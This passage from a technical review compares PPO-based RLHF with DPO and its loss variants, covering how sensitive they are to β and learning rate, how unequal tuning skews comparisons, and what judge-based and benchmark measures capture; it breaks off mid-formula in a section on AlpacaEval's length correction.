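The right number of epochs depends on the task. Xu and colleagues trained models with DPO for two epochs on dialogue but stopped after one on code, because DPO was already making the model worse. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that a second epoch made little difference for chat. DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval went from 10.5% to 11.0% for one 3B model and from 36.3% to 35.2% for another.

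### Three changes to PPO

Xu and colleagues added each change on top of the earlier ones. The HH-RLHF column gives the average score from a reward model that they didn't use in training. The other columns give the percentage of problems solved, within five attempts on APPS and within 10 or 1,000 on CodeContests.

| Version | HH-RLHF | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests, 10 | CodeContests, 1,000 |
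|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

Normalising the advantages means subtracting their average over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose one program in ten passes its tests and earns a reward of 10, while the rest earn 0. If the value model correctly predicts an average reward of 1, the advantages are +9 for a passing program and −1 for a failing one. If it wrongly predicts 4, they are +6 and −4. PPO then strongly discourages nine tenths of the policy's programs, with little indication of what to write instead. Normalisation turns both cases into +3 and −0.33, so it removes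 any error that the value model makes equally on every program. It also keeps the updates about the same size when the rewards vary more in one batch than in the next.

Larger batches make each update less dependent on luck. Plain PPO used 64 answers per batch, and the improved version used 512. If 1% of answers are correct programs, the larger batch cuts the chance of having no correct program in a batch from 53% to 0.6%.

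The third change makes the reference model a moving average of the policy's past parameters, so it slowly follows the policy. With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty grows as the policy improves and eventually limits further improvement. A moving reference model still discourages sudden changes but allows the policy to change more over a long run. This also changes the objective, because the penalty no longer measures distance from the SFT model.

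On HH-RLHF, plain PPO already achieved 94% of the final gain over SFT, and it scored 0.706 to DPO's 0.611. The three changes therefore reverse the ranking on code but not in dialogue. The type of reward probably explains much of the difference. In dialogue, the reward model gives every answer a graded score, so even a small, noisy batch contains useful comparisons, and a slightly clumsy reply still earns most of its reward. A program earns either the full reward or none, and one wrong token can break it. The SFT model could also solve many of the introductory problems before PPO training, so a bad update could destroy more existing ability. Xu and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

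On CodeContests, plain PPO did better than SFT only with fewer attempts per problem, although Xu and colleagues write that it improved on SFT. With 1,000 attempts, it solved 7.7% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for SFT. Plain PPO had apparently made the policy more reliable on some problems while reducing the variety of programs it generated.

The changes were added cumulatively, so the table can't show what each would do alone. For example, larger batches might have helped plain PPO a great deal if they had been added before normalisation.

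A better reference model can help DPO as well as PPO. Pan and colleagues first trained a policy with DPO or SimPO, then used it as the reference model for a new DPO run from the original starting point. Across four models, this raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval by an average of 2.5 points. The method works differently from PPO's moving reference because it changes how much weight DPO gives each pair.

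### How sensitive DPO is

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, β made little difference to DPO.

| β | PPO, HH-RLHF | DPO, HH-RLHF | PPO, APPS | DPO, APPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | – | 13.0% | – |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 14.9% | 12.3% |

PPO did better than DPO at every value of β, so a poor choice within this range can't explain why DPO did worse. If anything, PPO was more sensitive to β on HH-RLHF, where doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 removed most of PPO's lead.

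But the range is narrow, and later work often finds the best β for DPO below it. Pan and colleagues tried seven values from 0.005 to 1.0. The best was 0.005 for both of their models trained from base versions, 0.01 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and 0.05 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. An even lower value might have suited the first two, since 0.005 was the lowest tried. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored by GPT-4. Only β = 0.01 worked fairly well, and some other values made the model score lower than it had after SFT. The training curves looked similar for all the values, so the poor ones could not be identified from the curves.

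The most detailed study of DPO's settings, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, October 2026), trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a grid of learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. That gap was larger than DPO's gain over SFT, which was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings did worse than SFT.

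Researchers can't avoid this by copying settings from another paper. Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings often failed to carry over to a different model size or preference dataset. The best settings also depend on the benchmark. For the 4B model, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best results on chat benchmarks, but a rate five times as high was best on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

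Validation loss, the usual guide in machine learning, was little help in choosing settings. On a scale from 0 (best setting) to 1 (worst), the setting with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, and it was the worst setting for the model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains part of the problem. Besides setting how far apart the two log-ratios must be to fit a label, β multiplies the gradient. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss then pushes $\Delta$ upwards with a force of

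$$\beta \, \sigma(-\beta \Delta)$$

which is β/2 at the start of training. Suppose that learning effectively stops when this force drops below a small threshold $\tau$. If β is less than $2\tau$, the policy never leaves the reference model. Otherwise it stops at

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

Lowering β lets the policy move further only up to a point, below which the policy hardly learns at all. With $\tau$ = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate for one experiment, $\Delta$ is about 51 at β = 0.1, 275 at 0.01 and 424 at 0.002, but 0 at 0.001. In that experiment, which used Qwen3-4B, the KL divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, and it barely rose from zero at the smallest values of β.

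Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent, which makes the effect easy to see. AdamW, the optimiser in most DPO runs, rescales its steps and partly hides the effect until β is very small. At common values of 0.01 to 0.1, a lower β should therefore allow more movement. But β and the learning rate can partly compensate for each other, so a search that fixes one while varying the other may miss the best combination. Loss values at different β aren't comparable, and runs with almost the same loss curve can differ several-fold in KL divergence.

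Tuning the learning rate and β also involves a tradeoff between goals. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (April 2026) reports a sweep on a task where a model edits molecules to improve their properties. A higher learning rate generally made more edits succeed but kept less of the original molecule, and a higher β did the opposite. The best settings therefore depend on how a researcher scores the result.

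DPO isn't always this sensitive. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used DPO to train a small model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Changing the learning rate or β made only a modest difference. The task has one correct label per example, and SFT had already taught the model to do it well, so DPO had little left to change.

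### Setting β automatically

Several methods try to avoid the search by adjusting DPO during training. β-DPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts β to the quality of each batch of pairs. In the version that Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested for *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, the rule is

$$\beta_t = 0.05 \, \big[\, 1 + 0.2 \, (\bar{\Delta} - m_t) \,\big]$$

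where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of $\Delta$ over the selected pairs in the batch and $m_t$ is its running average. When the policy separates the pairs more clearly than usual, β rises and training becomes more cautious. The method also tends to leave out pairs with unusual values of $\Delta$. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is 5 above its running average, β doubles to 0.1. If it is 5 below, the formula gives zero, and a floor of 0.001 takes over.

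The results for β-DPO conflict. Liao and colleagues found that it had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO for three of their four models, by 0.6 to 5.3 points, and a lower one for the fourth. Khorasani and colleagues found that it won only 24.5% of comparisons with DPO on a 1B Llama model and 8.7% on an 8B one, where its answers were more than twice as long. Using β-DPO means tuning the numbers that control β instead of β itself. Khorasani and colleagues had tried three values of one of these numbers, the coefficient that is 0.2 in the formula, all on the 1B model. The lowest worked best, so β-DPO may have lost because it needed an even smaller coefficient.

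Liao and colleagues adapt a different quantity, the margin by which the chosen answer must beat the rejected one. Their method, RMiPO, requires a smaller margin when the prompt clearly favours the chosen answer. RMiPO's length-corrected win rate was 7.0 to 11.3 points higher than DPO's across all four models, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a reasonable β.

### Unequal searches and false winners

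Suppose that with randomly chosen settings, methods A and B both have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A researcher runs A once, with settings from an old paper, and tries 20 settings for B. The expected score is 50 for A and about 59 for B's best run. B will come out ahead 95% of the time, even though the methods are equally good.

The same search can hide a real advantage for A. If A's average were 55, B's best run would still be expected to win by 4 points. If A also had 20 trials, its best run would be expected to reach about 64 and beat B's by 5.

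Published searches for DPO vary this much in practice.

| Study | Values of β | Learning rates | DPO settings tried per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khorasani and colleagues | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3, plus several batch sizes |
| Mahadik and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.04, with extensions | 1 to 4 × 10⁻⁶, with extensions | At least 9 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.005 to 1.0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 15 |

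Khorasani and colleagues tried nine combinations of margin and learning rate for their own family of methods, but only one setting for DPO. Their best method beat DPO in 65% of comparisons on the 8B model, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that lead would remain after a search over DPO's β.

Xu and colleagues also spent more effort on PPO than on DPO. They improved the PPO procedure in three steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, but they tried only one learning rate for DPO and no β below 0.05. A better search of DPO settings might have narrowed PPO's lead. But closing it on HH-RLHF would have required raising DPO's score by 0.107, and the full range of settings they tried changed that score by only 0.014.

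Xu and colleagues' own results are evidence against blaming every PPO defeat on poor tuning. Spangher and colleagues, for instance, did not tune batch size, but increasing it made no difference to the score in Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment.

Large-scale evidence that tuning can change how algorithms rank comes from outside language modelling. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares ten algorithms for training robot control, navigation and Atari policies on recorded data. It covers 114 datasets, with up to 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset. The ten algorithms do not include DPO or PPO.

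The algorithm BCQ did better than IQL across 49 datasets with the settings that earlier papers recommended, but IQL did better after tuning. Plain imitation of the recorded behaviour, which often ranks near the bottom in earlier comparisons, rose to around the middle on the continuous-control tasks.

On those tasks, 25 to 50 trials were enough to get most of the improvement in score, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher can therefore find good settings for every method and still misidentify the best one. In Atari games, by contrast, the rankings settled after 10 to 25 trials while scores kept rising.

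Omi and colleagues also compared the effects of settings and random seeds, which change the starting parameters and the order of the data. Results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases. Repeating a badly tuned run with five seeds would therefore give a more precise estimate of its performance without showing how well the method performs when tuned properly. Among the best quarter of settings, however, results varied about as much between seeds as between settings, so seeds matter once the tuning is good.

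These policies are much smaller than language models, and all of them learned from fixed data, so the percentages and trial counts may not carry over to RLHF and DPO. But as the invented example shows, the same problem can arise whenever scores depend on the settings and one method's settings are searched more thoroughly than another's. Both conditions are present in the language-model studies.

### When less tuning is an advantage

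Giving both methods the same number of trials isn't obviously fair either. If one method works on the first attempt and the other needs 20, a developer who can do only a few runs should prefer the first, even if the second would eventually perform better. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO's smaller need for tuning as one of its advantages. *ξ-DPO* (2026) makes the same case for a newer variant, which matched or beat carefully tuned methods in most of the paper's tests without a long tuning search.

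DPO's shorter runs strengthen the argument. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, one RLHF run took about as long as nine DPO runs. In the invented example, nine attempts would raise the expected best score from 50 to 57. A comparison at equal compute should therefore allow DPO several times as many trials as PPO, whereas a comparison of the best each method can achieve should search both until the scores stop rising. A company that trains one large model a year may care more about the best achievable score, and a small team about the result at equal compute.

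A method with fewer settings isn't always more robust, though. When Xu and colleagues replaced the SFT reference model with the pretrained Code Llama 13B on APPS, DPO's average fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%. Mahadik and colleagues show that DPO needs a new search for settings for each model and dataset. They also found that the ranking of settings after 20% to 30% of training was already a useful guide to the final one, so a developer could try 15 settings with about as much compute as four full runs and finish only the most promising.

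## Loss variants, task difficulty and model size

Tuning DPO can only find the best policy that its loss leads to. If the loss is what limits DPO, a different one might close the gap with RLHF without a reward model or fresh answers. Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements, usually with evidence that theirs beats DPO. Two studies from 2026 compared many of them in a common set-up and found that few made much difference. In both studies, the ranking also changed with the task and model size.

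### What the variants change

On any one pair, DPO's loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$, keeps falling as Δ grows, where Δ is again the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. IPO (identity preference optimization) gives Δ a target instead:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and overshooting to 8 costs as much as stopping at 2.

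Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did away with pairs. Their method splits each preference pair into two separate training examples, one good and one bad. With $h_\theta(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, the losses are

$$L_{\text{good}} = -\lambda_g \, \sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(y) - z\big), \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = -\lambda_b \, \sigma\big(z - \beta h_\theta(y)\big)$$

Here $z$ is β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, and the two λs weight good and bad answers. KTO draws on prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point, and uses $z$ as that point.

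KTO also weights mistakes differently from DPO. DPO's weight on a pair keeps growing as the error grows. With λ = 1, KTO's weight peaks at 0.25 at the reference point and falls to 0.10 for an answer 2 units to the wrong side of that point. KTO therefore learns little from the examples the policy gets most wrong, some of which may be mislabeled.

SimPO and ORPO use an answer's average log-probability per token, $a(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $|y|$ is its length in tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model and required the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ:

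$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [a(y_c) - a(y_r)] - \gamma\big)$$

*SimPO* (2024) argues that a policy generates text according to its own probabilities, not their ratio to a reference model's. After DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the paper's training pairs. *AlphaPO* (2025) explains that SimPO's constant γ replaces a term in DPO's loss that depends on the reference model and varies from pair to pair.

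SimPO's β is on a different scale from DPO's. For two answers of 250 tokens each, SimPO with β = 2.5 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by 0.01, as DPO does with β = 0.01. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

ORPO does SFT and preference training in a single stage:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -a(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(o(y_c) - o(y_r)\big), \qquad o(y) = \log \frac{e^{a(y)}}{1 - e^{a(y)}}$$

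The first term is an SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second compares the two answers by their log-odds.

### Eight losses, each with its own settings

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses on fixed preference pairs. Every run in the main comparison started from an SFT model. The team tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and the whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

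Fitting ORPO into this scheme meant moving its SFT term into a separate first stage and multiplying the difference in log-odds by a β. With Llama 3.1 8B, one-stage ORPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval. Running SFT first and then only the preference term raised it to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%, but gave up the single-stage training that set ORPO apart. In the main experiments, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 added another 3.5 points at 8B and 7.0 points on Reddit summaries. For ASFT, another one-stage method based on log-odds, tuning β added 8.3 and 43.4 points.

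The table shows each loss at its best settings. The columns give the win rate against reference summaries for Reddit posts, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate after training on UltraFeedback, and the average share of problems solved across six mathematics tests. The mathematics results use Qwen 2.5 models, and the others use Llama models.

| Loss | Reddit, 3B | UltraFeedback, 3B | UltraFeedback, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
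|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

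DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise losses, which push each answer's score up or down separately, although Cal-DPO also includes a comparison. On UltraFeedback at 8B, the pairwise losses were within 1.5 points of one another and led the pointwise ones by 5.1 points on average. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on all three measures that Gorbatovski and colleagues used.

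Using a reference model or log-odds in the loss made no consistent difference. Tuning shrank some published advantages. Meng and colleagues had reported win rates of 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO with a Mistral 7B base model. In the newer study, SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why difficulty might matter

Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Suppose a policy gives the chosen answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap of 2. ASFT's pointwise loss, $-\log \sigma(r_c) - \log \sigma(-r_r)$, is 1.36 for these scores, but falls to 0.63 if both scores drop by 2, even though the gap stays the same. Training with ASFT therefore also corrects the average score for each prompt, which doesn't improve the ranking.

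On an easy task, they argue, a model has enough capacity to do both, so the losses tie. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity even to correct the averages, so they tie again. Pairwise losses should win on tasks of moderate difficulty. This account fits the table if summarising Reddit posts is easy for the 3B model and UltraFeedback is too hard for the 3B model but moderately difficult for the 8B model.

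One experiment tested the idea with tiny networks that scored pairs of numbers. Each example had a random number as the prompt and two random numbers as the answers, the larger of which was better. One version added 0.9 to both answers for half of the prompts, which changed the average but not the ranking. Without this shift, all the losses produced equally good rankings at every network size. With the shift, they did about equally well with one hidden unit, pairwise losses did best with three, and the gap closed above four. These results are averages over 1,000 runs.

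The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but its design favors the pairwise losses. The network receives each answer's number as an input, so under a pairwise loss it can rank the answers correctly by copying that number, while a pointwise loss also requires it to learn which prompts have the shift. Gorbatovski and colleagues also looked for the effect in their language models. At 8B, as predicted, differences between prompts accounted for more of the variation in scores after pairwise training than after pointwise training. The results at 3B were mixed.

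Their results don't show the full rise and fall of the gap on any one task. The gap grows from 3B to 8B on UltraFeedback and from 7B to 14B in mathematics, but neither series includes a model large enough for the gap to close, and the only easy case comes from a different task.

The tie at the hard end is also doubtful. On Arena-Hard, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones even at 3B. At that size, the pairwise losses IPO and SimPO averaged 6.6%, compared with 5.0% for the pointwise losses NCA and Cal-DPO. At 8B, the averages were 20.3% and 15.2%. The pairwise losses scored about a third higher at both sizes, so on this benchmark the gap looks smaller at 3B mainly because all the scores are low.

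### Twenty losses at one setting

Li tested more losses with far less tuning, using about 240 runs and 235 GPU-hours on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models. Li trained a 1.5B model five times with each of 20 methods, including DPO, on pairs built from GSM8K's training problems. The models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. After a correction for 19 comparisons, no variant did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, did significantly worse.

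Li concludes that switching the loss changes scores by about 1 point, but the test can't support so small a figure. Scores typically varied by about 2 points between runs, so with only five runs each, a variant needed a lead of about 6 points to count as significant. ORPO came first with 53.9%, about 4 points above DPO. The result is evidence against large gains, but not against a gain the size of ORPO's.

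A bug also kept the training examples in the same order whatever the random seed. Twelve of the twenty methods ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in test scores that Li reports for every method. Li then fixed the bug and retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO three times each at 1.5B, and their ranking didn't change.

Li writes that each variant used its published default settings, but SimPO ran with β = 0.1, far below the recommended 2.0 to 2.5. With γ = 0.5, the chosen answer reaches the required margin only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected answer's, which makes its tokens about 150 times as likely on average. At β = 2.5 and γ = 1, the required difference is 0.4, a factor of about 1.5. In Li's runs, the loss therefore kept pushing the two answers' probabilities apart at nearly full strength,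 and SimPO has no reference model to limit the change.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β for SimPO was 10 to 400 times the best β for DPO, depending on the model and task. A comparison that uses the same β for both can't be fair, so SimPO's last place at 1.5B is weak evidence about its loss function.

### SimPO's rise from last to first

Li found that SimPO did worst on small models and best on the largest. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

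| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

The 3B column looks wrong because the 3B model scores much lower than the 1.5B one. An answer counts only if it is in the required format. Under this strict rule, the 3B model scored 10.69% before training, but it scored 62.9% under a flexible rule that accepts other formats. SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered the flexible score, to between 40.6% and 44.3%. The column therefore mostly measures formatting, and the large improvement from 3B to 7B, which Li attributes to scale, is partly due to better formatting.

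Format affects the 7B result too. DPO leads under the flexible rule with 85.0%, followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and SFT (80.3%). SimPO drops from first under the strict rule to fourth. Li credits SimPO with unusually good formatting, but a well-formatted answer should score the same under both rules. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one, so the flexible rule must often have picked a wrong number when the correct one was in the required place. This could happen if the model kept writing after giving its answer.

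The training method changed along with the model size. Every parameter was trained in the smaller models in the table, while the 7B model was trained with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Li found little difference between LoRA and full training at 3B and concluded that LoRA didn't cause the reversal. But formatting dominated the scores at 3B, so this result is weak evidence about 7B.

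All the runs also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate for DPO on Qwen3 models rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fell through 14B. They ranked nine settings by chat performance at each size. The rankings agreed between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between a model in one group and a model in the other was negative. The setting that did best on all benchmarks combined at 1.7B did worst of the nine at 4B. Using one learning rate for every size can therefore help a method at one size and handicap it at another.

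The closest thing to a replication contradicts Li's result. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 7B for mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, but they tuned each loss and started from the base model instead of the Instruct version. The model trained with SimPO solved 78.9% of the problems, the lowest share among the eight losses, while the one trained with DPO solved 83.0%. At 14B, DPO still led SimPO, 87.3% to 85.9%.

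In other tuned comparisons, the order of SimPO and DPO follows the starting model and the data more than the size. Pan and colleagues measured these length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base with SFT | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base with SFT | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 51.7% |

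The base models trained on UltraFeedback's own answers, and the Instruct models trained on answers they had written themselves. In UltraFeedback, the shorter answer in a pair is on average 47% shorter than the longer one, while in the Instruct models' own pairs the difference is 22% to 30%. Pan and colleagues suggest that SimPO's averaging over tokens helps less when the two answers are similar in length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), 8B models trained on the same preference pairs averaged 62.4 across 11 benchmarks with a tuned SimPO and 63.4 with DPO.

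### From easy problems to hard ones

In Li's study, 1.5B models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and GRPO differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task a model trains on. The models trained only on GSM8K, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of algorithm stops mattering when problems get hard.

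The training may have had little effect on how well the models solved competition problems. It barely affected general reasoning, where every trained model's average stayed within 0.3 points of the original's. With 5,000 problems, a MATH score near 27% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the whole spread of MATH scores is within the noise. SimPO's move from last on GSM8K to second on MATH is therefore not evidence of a real reversal.

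Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics runs suggest that losses can differ just as much on hard problems. The runs used about 53,000 preference pairs from a separate mathematics dataset. At 7B, the best and worst of the eight losses were 4.1 points apart on GSM8K and 4.3 points apart on 500 MATH problems. At 14B, the gaps were 3.8 and 4.7 points. All eight losses also raised the 7B model's MATH score by at least 9 points over SFT, so here preference training did change the ability the test measured.

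### Larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated either study with models above 14B. The best evidence at larger sizes is older. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mix of three preference datasets and compared DPO with three other methods that learn from fixed data. The differences between methods were significant only at 13B and above. Up to 7B, preference training barely improved on SFT.

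One of those methods applied PPO's loss to stored answers, with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO at every model size except 30B, where it did clearly worse, so testing only models up to 13B would have missed the difference.

KTO's results cast doubt on the claim that pairwise losses are better. KTO scores each answer alone, yet Ethayarajh and colleagues report that it matched or beat DPO in models from 1B to 30B parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't include KTO in their study. In Li's runs, KTO was 2 points ahead of DPO at 1.5B and almost 4 behind at 7B. Which of the two did better also varied in Karouzos and colleagues' tests on new domains. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best everywhere.

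### What this means for RLHF

In both 2026 studies, no variant clearly improved on DPO when all of them learned from the same fixed pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues provide the stronger evidence because they tuned each loss. Their best alternative beat DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval at 8B. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, GRPO beat offline DPO by 22 points on the same benchmark, though without the correction for length. Changing the loss while keeping the same fixed pairs is therefore unlikely to close a gap that large.

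Neither study includes RLHF. Gorbatovski and colleagues used only fixed data. Li ran GRPO and two related methods only at 0.5B and 1.5B, using an answer check instead of a reward model. The reversals at 7B are all among methods that learn from fixed data, so they don't show how RLHF's performance relative to DPO changes with model size.

Xu and colleagues' programming experiments suggest that PPO's relative advantage over iterative DPO grows with task difficulty, though they used automatic tests as the reward. With Code Llama 34B, PPO solved 1.3 times as many introductory problems as iterative DPO, 1.9 times as many interview problems and 2.5 times as many competition problems. Its advantage didn't grow steadily with model size. On introductory problems, PPO led by 8.5 points at 7B, 3.4 at 13B and 10.2 at 34B.

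## What the comparisons measure and which ones are missing

Xu and colleagues counted programs that passed their tests, while Rafailov and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 or a person preferred a summary. The winner is called "better" in both cases, but a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Researchers have compared RLHF and DPO on at least six measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
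|---|---|---|
| Judge win rate | Prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer | Errors the judge overlooks |
| Reward score | Average score from a reward model | Anything the reward model misjudges |
| Benchmark accuracy | Questions answered correctly | Tone, clarity and tasks without a fixed answer |
| Safety rate | Risky requests handled safely | Helpfulness |
| Diversity | How much several answers to one prompt differ | Whether the answers are any good |
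| Reward per unit of KL | Reward gained for the distance moved from the reference model | Whether the reward is the right one |

### Two models that trade places

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the scores of the Allen Institute for AI's 32B Instruct model after each stage of training. The last two stages were DPO and then reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with automatic checks.

| Test | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
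|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MATH | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 57.9 |

The DPO model is 9.9 points better on AlpacaEval, and the final model is 6.8 points better on MATH. For the 7B models, the order was reversed on both tests. Which model has the higher average depends on the tests included. The DPO model has the higher mean on AlpacaEval and MATH, 78.2 to 76.6, but the final model has the higher mean when AIME replaces MATH, 58.9 to 46.5.

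Measuring diversity can also reverse which method looks better. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the 7B Olmo 3 models. A judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but those stories varied 63% less in meaning. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept nearly all of the variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems at the first attempt and the fully trained reasoning model solved 93%. Given 16 attempts, every model solved between 94% and 97%, so nearly all of the gain came from solving the same problems more reliably.

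To compare reward per unit of KL, researchers need more than one run of each method. Suppose policy A has a reward of 2.0 at a KL divergence of 10, and policy B has 2.3 at 40. They score equally on the RLHF objective when β = 0.01, but A scores higher when β is larger and B when it is smaller. Rafailov and colleagues therefore plotted reward across a range of KL divergences in their sentiment experiment, and Gorbatovski and colleagues drew similar curves for their eight losses. Overoptimisation is another reason to report KL divergence. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier recipe from the Allen Institute, average benchmark scores usually fell as reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point.

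### How far to trust the judge

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much length affects the result. The baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

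AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left( q + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + d_x \right)$$

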